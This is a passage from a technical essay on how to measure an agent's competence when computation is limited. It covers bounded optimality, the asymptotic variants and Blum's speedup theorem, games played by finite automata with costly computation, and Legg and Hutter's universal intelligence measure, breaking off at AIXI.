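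Chomsky's linguistic competence leaves out memory and attention, whereas the post's competence includes every resource the agent has, so it is closer to what Chomsky calls performance. "Understanding" is the post's closest term to linguistic competence, although it covers the algorithm as well as the knowledge the algorithm uses.

The commenters mostly liked the distinction but questioned where one level ends and the next begins. One offered, as an example of level 3, a hunter-gatherer who cannot climb a thorny tree and works out that a long branch will knock down the fruit. The post's author answered that this could be pure level 2, since a person can combine existing ideas about branches and loose objects without revising any of them. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from behaviour alone which level produced it.

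Another commenter proposed that intelligence is the ability to form accurate beliefs, and that competence is closer to instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving goals. The author agreed about intelligence but found this view of competence too narrow, because it seemed to cover only "cognitive competence". The author also had trouble separating cognitive from non-cognitive competence, because the body implements both. The author suggested that a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system must pass, might separate them. Properties on the blanket's surface would belong to the interface with the world, and properties within it to cognition and internal regulation. The author expected feedback between the two to blur this division.

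Even a perfectly sharp Markov blanket would answer only part of the question. It would put the legs and eyes at the surface and the thinking inside, but the processor and memory would also be inside, and the blanket wouldn't separate them from the software they run. The case of the missing legs is persuasive because legs take no part in thinking, so it is harder to make the same case for computing power, which the agent needs in order to think.

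In the same exchange, the author wondered whether the ability to form accurate beliefs includes deciding what to learn about when resources are scarce. The commenter thought it did not, arguing that using computation on one thing instead of another is an action. On that view, an agent uses computing power as it uses money, and an intelligent agent can still waste it.

### From speakers to agents

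The suspicion that memory is an excuse applies equally to the claim that an agent is competent but short of computing power. Chess programmers can answer it by giving the program more time and replaying the games. The claim then becomes a prediction, which is precise if it includes how much more time the program needs. Linguists can give a listener pencil and paper, but this also lets her reread the sentence and try a different method, so her success does not show that she lacked only memory.

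MacDonald and Christiansen's argument applies only partly to agents that are trained networks. Adding units does not by itself improve a trained network's memory. An engineer can copy every unit and split its outgoing connections between the copies, but the larger network makes the same predictions until further training changes its connection strengths, and with them its knowledge. However, a simulated network is also a program on an ordinary computer, and anyone can change the computer's speed without changing the connection strengths. A faster computer produces the same predictions sooner, which matters only if there is a deadline. The capacity that MacDonald and Christiansen found inseparable from knowledge therefore belongs to the program, so their argument does not rule out a boundary between the program and the machine, although nobody has found a comparable boundary in the human brain.

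Chomsky's idealisation transfers badly to agents. A grammar determines which sentences are correct regardless of anyone's memory, so ideal speakers of English and Dutch would still differ without any limits. An agent's competence is its ability to achieve goals, and much of a good program consists of ways to manage with limited computation. For example, Stockfish's methods for choosing which moves to skip would be of no benefit if it had unlimited computation.

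## Choosing the best program for a fixed machine

If a good program consists largely of ways to manage with limited computation, a designer has to know the limits before choosing a program. Russell and Subramanian built their theory of bounded agents on this idea. They treat the machine as fixed and ask which program makes the best use of it, because designers control programs rather than individual actions.

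The answer depends on a machine $M$, a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ in which environment $E$ occurs with probability $p(E)$, and a utility function that scores whatever happens. The value $V(l, M, E)$ is the score of the history of events that follows when program $l$ runs on $M$ in $E$. A bounded-optimal program has the highest average value over the environments among all the programs that $M$ can run, a set written $\mathcal{L}_M$:

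$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \sum_{E} p(E)\,V(l, M, E)$$

Other standards of rationality leave the machine out, at least in part. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived, as if deciding took no time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A metalevel rational agent picks the best combination of computations and action for each decision, but the standard doesn't count the time it takes to pick them.

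These standards differ greatly in chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that it may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. It would also keep searching after it had lost on time. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them, though nobody knows which, has the best expected score under tournament conditions and is therefore bounded optimal for that computer.

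The definition doesn't limit the work of finding the program. If the best use of some of the 8 megabytes is a table of openings that took years to compute, the bounded-optimal program contains that table. The machine's speed and memory limit the agent's computation but not its designer's, as with the transformer that played chess without searching. When Russell and Subramanian let a learning algorithm supply parts of the program, they keep that algorithm outside the agent as well.

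### An automated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian use the example of a mail-sorting machine to show that bounded-optimal programs can be found. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it hasn't sorted or rejected a letter before the next one arrives, the letters jam. Sending a letter to the correct bin scores 1, sending it to the wrong bin scores 0, and rejecting it scores at least 0.

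The program is a sequence of decision procedures, which could be neural networks of different sizes. Procedure $r_i$ takes time $t_i$ and has quality $q_i$, the expected score from following its recommendation. The machine runs the procedures in order on the same letter, and at the deadline it acts on the best recommendation it has.

If the deadline is known, the best program is a single procedure, the one of highest quality that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs $c$, a single procedure is again best, the one with the highest $q_i - ct_i$. But if the deadline is random, a rough answer obtained early is a useful insurance, and a sequence can beat every single procedure. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th procedure in a sequence of $m$ finishes, $Q_i$ the best quality among the first $i$, and $P(t)$ the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$.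 The value of the sequence $s$ is

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)\right] Q_i$$

with $P(T_{m+1})$ set to 1, since the last answer stands until the deadline comes.

Russell and Subramanian's small example has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-second interval. The sequence $r_1r_2$ has an answer of quality 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that, so its value is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. No sequence does better on this machine. The same calculation with the running times doubled or halved gives the values on a slower and a faster machine, with the best in each column in bold:

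| Program | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | **0.12** | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | **0.25** | 0.375 |
| $r_3$ | 0 | 0.21 | **0.455** |
| $r_1r_2$ | **0.12** | **0.25** | 0.375 |
| $r_1r_3$ | **0.12** | 0.21 | **0.455** |
| $r_2r_3$ | 0 | **0.25** | **0.455** |
| $r_1r_2r_3$ | **0.12** | **0.25** | 0.435 |

Running a procedure after a better one never helps, so the table covers every sequence worth considering. No sequence is best at all three speeds. The program $r_2$ achieves 100% of the best possible performance on the original machine, 82% on the faster one, and 0% on the slower one, where it finishes only as the ten seconds run out. A program's performance is therefore well defined for each machine but differs between machines, even when measured as a share of the best possible.

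In a larger simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 networks to choose from and varied how often letters arrived. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence earned about 7% more utility per second. Both ran on the same machine, so the gain came entirely from the program. When letters arrived every one to four seconds, a few short procedures worked better than one long one. A faster stream of letters has the same effect on the choice of program as a slower machine, just as speed and time were interchangeable in the prime test.

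The model also divides the time limit among the procedures, the machine and the utility function. It treats running times as properties of the procedures, although a procedure has a running time only on a given machine. When the deadline comes, the machine, not the program, selects the best finished answer. Russell and Subramanian place the deadline itself mainly in the utility function, which sets how much late actions are worth, rather than in the description of the environment.

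### Ignoring constant factors

Strict bounded optimality is a demanding standard, since a program fails it if any other program on the same machine does slightly better. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem in the study of algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same with asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the machine $M$ made $k$ times as fast. Then $l$ is asymptotically bounded optimal on $M$ if

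$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \;\Rightarrow\; V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

This means that $l$, given some constant speedup $k$, does at least as well as any rival $l'$ does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The same $k$ must work against every rival. In a second version of the definition, $kM$ has $k$ times the memory of $M$ instead of $k$ times the speed. A third version uses the average value over the environments and drops the condition on $n$.

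In an invented sorting task, no program can sort $n$ items in fewer than $n\log_2 n$ steps. Program A takes $10n\log_2 n$ steps and program B takes $n^2$. On a machine ten times as fast, A finishes as soon as any program could on the original machine, so A is asymptotically bounded optimal. B would need a speedup of $n/\log_2 n$, which is about 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million. Because this speedup keeps growing with $n$, no constant is enough, and B does not qualify. The definition allows the tenfold difference between A and the ideal program, which could come from clumsy code or a slow processor.

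There is a good case for assigning constant factors to the machine. A designer can let each cell of a Turing machine's tape hold several of the old symbols, which can cut a program's running time by almost any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. The number of symbols a cell can hold is a property of the hardware. Russell and Subramanian also prove that their definition picks out the same programs as the usual definition of an optimal algorithm if only correct answers score and earlier ones score more.

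Russell and Subramanian make the machine faster instead of giving the program more time, because the programs they study decide for themselves how long to think. The textbook section *Computational Limits*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example of an agent whose answers improve as it computes, but for which every moment of delay carries a penalty. Its net value peaks after about 2.5 units of time, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its initial guess. Making this agent think past the peak would lower its net value, whereas a faster machine would let it reach good answers earlier. Slowing the whole environment down would have the same effect, but Russell and Subramanian consider that description less realistic.

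Under this definition, a program's merit still depends partly on the machine's speed, as the three mail-sorting procedures show in the average-case version. At any machine speed, $r_1$ alone is worth at most 0.2. On the half-speed machine the best possible value is 0.12, which $r_1$ achieves, so it counts as asymptotically bounded optimal there. On the original machine the best value is 0.25, which $r_1$ cannot reach with any speedup. On a machine four times as fast as the original, the best value is about 0.58. This also rules out $r_2$ and $r_1r_2$, which cannot exceed 0.5, and leaves only the sequences that contain $r_3$.

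This cannot happen in the sorting example, because changing the speed of $M$ changes every program's running time by the same factor. But for agents that trade quality against time, the definition still needs "on $M$". Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay good over a fairly wide range of speeds, unless the machine is so small that minor changes alter the best design or so powerful that it can compute the ideal decision.

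### One program for every deadline

A designer may know the machine but not the deadline. Russell and Subramanian call a program universally asymptotically bounded optimal if it is asymptotically bounded optimal for every value function in a family whose members differ only in how the value of an action depends on time. They construct such programs with a method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The constructed program runs a sequence of programs $l_0, l_1, l_2, \ldots$ in turn and keeps the best result so far. Each program in the sequence is the best for a known deadline, and the deadlines double from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, $4\varepsilon$ and so on.

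The cost of not knowing the deadline is a factor of four in speed. Suppose a rival acts at time $t$ on the original machine, with $t$ between $2^{j-1}\varepsilon$ and $2^j\varepsilon$. The component $l_j$ has a deadline of $2^j\varepsilon$ and so does at least as well as the rival. The combined program finishes $l_j$ after at most

$$(1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^j)\varepsilon < 2^{j+1}\varepsilon = 4 \times 2^{j-1}\varepsilon \le 4t$$

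On a machine four times as fast, it finishes before $t$. If the components are only asymptotically optimal, and component $j$ needs a speedup of $k_j$, the total factor is four times the largest $k_j$. The guarantee therefore also requires a single upper bound on all the $k_j$.

With the three mail-sorting procedures and $\varepsilon$ set to one second, the components are "do nothing", $r_1$, $r_1$ again, and $r_3$. Under the random ten-second deadline, the universal program has a value of 0.16 on the original machine, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence. On a machine four times as fast, its value is about 0.55, and it is ahead at every moment of $r_1r_2$ on the original machine. In this case a speedup of about 1.6 would have been enough. But the best sequence also improves on the faster machine, to about 0.58, so it is still better than the universal program when both run on the same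 hardware.

Four is also the best factor that any schedule of this kind can guarantee. If each run lasts $b$ times as long as the one before, the worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when the total time spent approaches $b^2/(b-1)$ times the length of the longest completed run. This ratio is 4 for $b = 2$ and 4.5 for $b = 1.5$ or $b = 3$. According to *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018), researchers later proved that no other schedule improves on 4 for a single problem on one processor. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that under very mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets the ratio as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruption. A designer who doesn't know when the environment will interrupt the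 agent can use the ratio to decide how fast the agent's machine must be.

The combined program also needs a rule for when to stop. If an answer loses value with each second of thinking, the best time to stop depends on how fast it loses value, which the program cannot calculate from its components. Russell and Subramanian solve this either with a percept that signals the deadline or with an aspiration level, the answer quality at which the program stops. The designer calculates the aspiration level separately for each value function, so this method still relies on the designer for some information about timing.

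### Differences that no constant covers

In practice, constant factors can determine which program is best. In the sorting example, program B is faster than program A on every list of up to 58 items, so an agent that only sorts lists that short should use B, even though A is asymptotically bounded optimal and B is not. If the environment contains no lists above a certain length, every program satisfies the worst-case definition, because $n_0$ can exceed that length. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by assuming that environments can be arbitrarily complex.

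Chess on an ordinary board has a fixed size, so only the average-case version of the definition is informative there, and it is too permissive. Exhaustive search qualifies wherever perfect play earns the highest score, because a speedup $k$ of around $10^{50}$ would let it finish within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian anticipate this and say they would be content with an asymptotically optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous", but the definition does not include that condition and they give no threshold. A speedup of 4 is clearly acceptable and one of $10^{50}$ is not, but whether 1,000 is acceptable depends on which machines the designer has available.

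Memory is a separate limit, since a faster processor does not help a program whose tables do not fit in memory. Game theorists sometimes limit only memory, by restricting players to automata with a fixed number of internal states. Memory and time can partly replace each other, but not at a constant rate. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation taking $t$ steps on a multitape Turing machine, which has several tapes for memory, needs only about $\sqrt{t\log t}$ cells of memory. For a trillion steps, this is roughly six million cells, ignoring the constant. The best earlier result, from the 1970s, reduced the memory only to about $t/\log t$.

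But the method that saves this memory is extremely slow. It divides the computation into blocks and recomputes their results instead of storing them all, and the work for each block grows exponentially with the block's length. A machine with little memory can therefore do a long computation in principle, but the extra time grows too fast for any constant speedup to offset. Williams's theorem also implies that some problems can be solved with memory proportional to the input's length $n$ but take almost $n^2$ steps. For these problems, doubling the input's length doubles the memory needed but nearly quadruples the time. The fast and large versions of $kM$ help in different ways, and a program can be asymptotically optimal with one and not with the other.

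The definition also compares a machine only with a faster or larger copy of itself. If a designer moves a program to a different type of machine, the known simulation methods can slow it by more than a constant factor. A two-tape Turing machine can simulate one with more tapes in about $t\log t$ steps instead of $t$. A random-access machine can go straight to any memory location, as an ordinary computer can, and a multitape machine may need about $t^2$ steps to simulate it. For a program of a million steps, these are slowdowns of about 20 times and up to a million times, again ignoring constants. These figures are upper limits, and Williams notes that computer scientists still do not know whether random-access machines can solve some problems in linear time that multitape machines cannot. Without a faster simulation, a program that is asymptotically bounded optimal on one type of machine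 is not guaranteed to be so on another.

Memory requirements depend less on the type of machine than running times do. Almost all standard models that count every bit of storage can solve the same problems with the same amount of memory, up to a constant factor. A standard of merit based on memory is therefore more likely to be independent of the type of machine than one based on time, but bounded agents are mostly limited by time.

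### Problems with no fastest program

Both definitions compare a program with the best available, and in 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems there is no best. His speedup theorem lets anyone choose how large an improvement to ask for, as long as it is computable. If the choice is an exponential improvement, the theorem guarantees a yes-or-no problem such that, for every program $i$ that solves it, some other program $j$ also solves it and

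$$2^{\Phi_j(x)} \le \Phi_i(x) \quad \text{for all but finitely many inputs } x$$

where $\Phi$ is the running time. Where program $i$ takes a million steps, program $j$ takes fewer than 20. A third program then improves on $j$ by the same margin, again with finitely many exceptions, and the sequence never ends. A version of the theorem holds for memory too.

Strict bounded optimality avoids this problem. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, points out that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, must do better than all the others. Blum's endless sequence of programs cannot fit on such a machine. Each program's advantage may also appear only on inputs larger than any the machine will receive.

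An asymptotically bounded optimal program may not exist if the machine has unlimited memory, like the universal Turing machine that Russell and Subramanian use to connect their definition with the usual theory of algorithms. Blum's problem has no such program. For any program $i$ that solves it, there is another program $j$ such that $i$ takes at least $2^{\Phi_j(x)}$ units of time on large inputs. On a machine $k$ times faster, $i$ still takes at least $2^{\Phi_j(x)}/k$, which exceeds $\Phi_j(x)$ once $\Phi_j(x)$ is large enough, whatever the value of $k$. Program $j$ on the original machine is therefore faster than $i$ on the faster machine, so $i$ is not asymptotically bounded optimal, and the same argument applies to $j$ and every other program for the problem.

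The theorem does not show that every problem is like this. Sorting by comparing pairs of items, for example, has programs that are optimal up to a constant factor. But a designer cannot assume that a given task has an asymptotically optimal program. If it doesn't, there is no best program to compare others with until the designer specifies a finite machine.

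## Players who choose machines and pay for computation

Specifying a finite machine determines which program is best only if the environment does not adapt to that machine. In a game, the other player has a machine too, and each player's best strategy depends on what the other can compute. Game theorists have modelled such games since the 1980s, some by limiting the players' memory and others by reducing a player's payoff according to how much memory it uses.

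### Machines that cannot count to the last round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, uses these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Suppose the players meet for $N$ rounds and both know $N$. Neither can be rewarded or punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round $N-1$ can then change the last round, so they defect in round $N-1$ too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. In every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), both players defect in every round.

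This argument, called backward induction, assumes that the players can follow any strategy. A finite automaton cannot, because it has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Two states are enough for tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Against tit for tat, the only profitable deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 1 point. Defecting earlier also gains 1 point but loses at least 2 in the next round. To defect for the first time in round $N$, an automaton needs $N$ states to count the rounds. With fewer states, it returns to an earlier state by round $N$ and repeats the same moves for as long as its partner cooperates. So if both players have $k$ states, with $2 \le k < N$, neither can carry out the deviation and tit for tat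 is an equilibrium, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains.

In a ten-round game, the total payoffs depend on both players' memories:

| States, player 1 | States, player 2 | An equilibrium | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 | both play tit for tat | 30 and 30 |
| 10 or more | 2 to 8 | player 1 defects in round 10 only | 31 and 27 |
| 1,023 or more | 1,023 or more | both defect throughout | 10 and 10 |

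In the second row, player 1 also threatens to defect for the rest of the game if player 2 defects early. An automaton with 1,023 ($2^{10}-1$) states has one for every possible record of the partner's moves before each round. It can play any strategy, so backward induction applies again and every equilibrium gives each player 10 points. With smaller automata, the game also has equilibria not shown in the table, including one in which both players always defect, so a small memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

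Against a fixed partner, extra states never lower the score a player can achieve, because a larger automaton can play every strategy that a smaller one can. But when both players go from 9 states to 1,023, both totals can fall from 30 to 10. A player with 1,023 states can score 31 or 10, depending on the partner's memory. Anyone reporting a competence score for such a player therefore has to specify both players' machines.

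### Neyman's theorem

Automata that are large enough to count the rounds can still come close to full cooperation. The game theorist Abraham Neyman announced this result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the condition exactly. Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the numbers of states. For every positive integer $k$ there is a length $T_0$ such that, if $T \ge T_0$ and

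$$T^{1/k} \le \min(m_1, m_2) \le \max(m_1, m_2) \le T^k,$$

the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoffs are within $1/k$ of full cooperation. The players may choose their automata at random. For $k = 2$ and 10,000 rounds, the condition allows anything from 100 to 100 million states, and each player averages at least 2.5 points per round, provided that 10,000 rounds is long enough. Neyman gives no value for $T_0$.

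An automaton with 100 million states could easily count to 10,000, so the equilibrium has to use up its memory. The players begin with a string of moves that Rubinstein calls "a password to heaven". Following it takes up the states that a player would need to recognize when to defect. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern complex enough to fill a machine's memory will collapse under any noise.

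The limit on memory can be very high. Neyman shows that near-cooperation remains possible in long games even if only one player's memory is limited, as long as that player's number of states grows with the length of the game but more slowly than any exponential. If both players' numbers of states grow exponentially and fast enough, the players again defect throughout.

Extra memory must also be very large to help in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) that in such games, a player whose number of states is the square of the opponent's, or any other fixed power of it, gains nothing in the limit as both automata grow. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The smaller automaton can repeat a random sequence of $n$ moves, and the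 larger one needs a number of states exponential in $n$ to exploit this. With enough states, it can try guesses until one fits, and then win almost every round.

Some machines cannot be ranked by size in this way. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies a game between an automaton and a perceptron, a simple artificial neuron that weighs its inputs. Each can play strategies that the other cannot, so neither has strictly more computing power.

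### From a limit to a price

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) lets players choose automata of any size. Players care first about their average payoff, but between two automata that earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states. The game never ends, so there is no last round in which a player could defect without being punished. Without this preference for fewer states, two players could cooperate for ever by threatening to answer any defection with permanent defection.

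The fee undermines this threat. Neither player ever defects, so neither uses the punishing state, and one of them drops it to save the fee. That player's automaton then cooperates unconditionally, and the partner can exploit it. Rubinstein shows that if players may drop states at any point in the game, they either defect throughout or take turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, strict alternation earns 2 points per round instead of 3. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) requires only that the automata be the best choice at the start of the game, which makes full cooperation possible again. The players can defect together once, to prove that they still have the punishing state, and cooperate from then on.

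Hernández and Solan (2010), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, object that a player with a vanishing fee would switch to an enormously larger automaton to gain one cent. They charge a real price $c$ per state. If $\gamma_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and $|M_i|$ the number of states in the automaton, the player maximises

$$U_i = \gamma_i - c\,|M_i|.$$

Even when $c$ is close to zero, the results differ from those with a vanishing fee, and many more payoff combinations are possible in equilibrium. This is partly because Hernández and Solan also let players choose automata at random. They point out that the same scheme covers a hard limit, where the price is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it.

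The outcome also depends on which aspect of computation the modeller penalises. In *finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a simulated population of automata evolves towards cooperation. A penalty on the number of states destroys this cooperation, but a penalty on how often an automaton changes state does not.

### Paying to test a prime

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the idea from memory to computation of any kind. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which reads the player's private information and returns an action. A complexity function assigns the machine a number for each input, which may represent its running time, memory use or program length. The player's utility $u_i(\vec t, \vec a, \vec c\,)$ depends on all the players' information, actions and complexities, so a player may care only that her machine finishes before her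 rival's.

Their one-player example resembles the earlier prime test, with a charge in place of the deadline. The player must choose a machine before seeing a random odd number between $2^{100}$ and $2^{101}$. A correct verdict of "prime" or "composite" earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and "pass" earns 1. A machine that runs for less than 2 units of time pays nothing, and any other machine pays 2. Printing a fixed answer takes 1 unit, but testing a number of this size always takes more than 2. About one in 35 odd numbers in this range is prime, which gives these averages:

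| Machine | Average payoff | Charge | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, then answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always "composite" | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |
| Always "prime" | about −971 | 0 | about −971 |

The best machine always passes. Without the charge, the best machine would test the number and earn 2.

For any particular number, some machine prints the correct verdict immediately and earns 2 without computing anything. The player cannot exploit this because they must use the same machine for every number. But Halpern and Pass charge nothing for choosing the machine, just as bounded optimality leaves out the designer's work. They also assume that the player already knows what every machine costs on every input, which *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) lists as a problem with the approach. A modeller can add a charge for finding a better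 machine, as *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) suggests, but must then decide how large that charge should be.

### A game with no equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the ordinary game's only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises.

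If both players randomise, each has an average utility of $0 - 2 = -2$, with the 2 deducted for computation. Either can switch to always playing rock, which still ties on average but has a deduction of only 1, for a utility of −1. The other player can then always play paper and get $1 - 1 = 0$, the first player can reply with scissors, and so on without end. No other pair of machines is stable either. Whatever the opponent does, the best single move earns at least as much as any random mixture before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller by 1, so no player randomises in equilibrium. If each player sticks to one move, whoever is not winning can switch to the move that beats the opponent's.

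Halpern and Pass get the same result without lowering a player's payoff for using randomness as such. Suppose computation lowers the payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most $s$ times can only produce probabilities of the form $m/2^s$, and none of these is exactly one third. Some fixed reply is therefore always slightly better, so no exact equilibrium exists, although the players can get close enough to one that neither would gain much by switching. They prove that if computation, including randomising, never lowers payoffs, an equilibrium exists in every game of this kind with computable payoffs, finitely many inputs and a limit on output length.

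With the original charges, each machine still has a definite score against any given opponent and a definite worst case, which is −2 for the best machines of both kinds. But in rock-paper-scissors, no two choices are each the best against the other, so the game no longer has a score for two players who each make their best choice against the other.

### Who sets the price

When the modeller subtracts the cost of computation from the payoff, computing power is something the agent spends in pursuit of its goal, like money, rather than a part of the agent or a limit imposed by its surroundings. Once the price of computation and the other players' choices are fixed, each machine has a single net payoff, and the modeller doesn't need to choose a work budget separately.

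A machine's score depends on the price of computation. If testing for primality costs $q$, the testing machine scores $2 - q$ and the passing machine scores 1. The testing machine leads by half a point at a price of 0.5, ties at 1, and trails by a point at 2, although neither machine has changed. The score also combines earnings and spending, so a program that earns 10 and spends 9 gets the same score as one that earns 1 and spends nothing. If the price halves, the first program's score rises to 5.5 and the second's stays at 1.

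The machine's speed can still affect the agent's score. If the modeller deducts from the score for each second of computation, a processor twice as fast halves the deduction, but if the deduction is for each step, the faster processor makes no difference. The choice of unit therefore decides whether the agent gets credit for its hardware, which the boundary was supposed to settle.

One agent can also pay for computation that another performs. Hernández and Solan give the example of an employer training a salesperson. Longer training is like adding states to an automaton, because it prepares the salesperson for more situations, and the employer weighs the extra profit against the cost. The payoff before training costs measures the salesperson's competence, and subtracting those costs gives the employer's success.

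Sometimes the modeller can look up the price of computation. A firm that rents computers to earn money, for example, measures both its costs and its goal in money. A chess player who wants to win has no such exchange rate between seconds and points, so the modeller has to supply one. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a suitable choice of costs can make any computable strategy the best one. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are not optimal, because switching takes effort. That is a reason to include a cost, but the cost needs a separate test, as the memory limit in linguistics does.

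Halpern and Pass suggest such a test for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their version of tit for tat needs no memory, because the machine receives the partner's last move as an input, but a machine that defects only in the last round must keep track of the round number. With their payoffs, that defection gains 2 points before discounting, which multiplies the payoff of round $m$ by $\delta^m$. Suppose that using any memory reduces a player's total payoff by $\alpha$. In a game of $N > 2$ rounds, with $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, tit for tat is then an equilibrium when $\alpha \ge 2\delta^N$. For $\delta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this holds in games of 29 rounds or more. In shorter games, a player does better by counting rounds and defecting in the last one.

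The experiment would give some players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If they defect near the end more often than players without one, remembering the round number probably takes effort that players would rather avoid. To estimate how many points they would give up to avoid it, the experimenters would also have to vary the reward for defecting in the last round and find the reward at which players without a counter start to keep count.

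## Scoring a policy with its computation left out

Halpern and Pass had to decide how much computation would count against a machine before they could score it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence needs no such penalty, and no limit on computation, because it scores a policy and leaves open how the agent arrives at its actions. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) allows the policy to come from a computer, a person pressing buttons or a function that no computer could calculate. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs.

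For each environment $\mu$, the value $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect. Legg and Hutter consider only computable environments in which this total never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, and give simpler environments more weight. The complexity $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, and the universal intelligence of $\pi$ is

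$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Three environments are enough for a toy version of the sum. The first two simplify examples by Legg and Hutter. In each, the agent can "climb" or "rest", and the rewards halve from one cycle to the next:

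- **Alternate** pays $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if the agent's action differs from its previous one.
- **Slide** is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom pays $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing pays nothing, but in the cycle after a climb the agent slides down and receives $2^{-k}$ whatever it does.
- **Repeat** pays $2^{-k}$ if the agent's action is the same as its previous one.

One policy alternates, starting with "climb", and the other always rests. In Slide, the alternating policy collects $\frac14 + \frac1{16} + \cdots = \frac13$, while the resting policy collects $\frac1{32} + \frac1{64} + \cdots = \frac1{16}$.

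| Environment | Description length (invented) | Weight | Value of alternating | Value of resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| Repeat | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.073 | 0.033 |

The alternating policy has the higher score, however much or little computation went into choosing its actions.

Some researchers define intelligence as the good use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter consider the requirement of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, those limits affect every agent anyway and the definition need not mention them. They also argue that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter would even give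 a high score to an absurdly large lookup table if its answers worked in a wide range of environments. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate but important quantity.

The first half of this argument works for physical agents because the machine has already shaped the policy, as in the prime test. The program by itself also has a definite score in environments that wait for it to finish, but that score assumes unlimited time and gives no credit for efficiency. To include a deadline, the modeller has to make "pass" one of the actions and know when the machine would send it.

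### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI is the policy with the highest universal intelligence. In each cycle, it gives every environment a probability based on that environment's weight and how well that environment predicted the percepts so far. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and percepts and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

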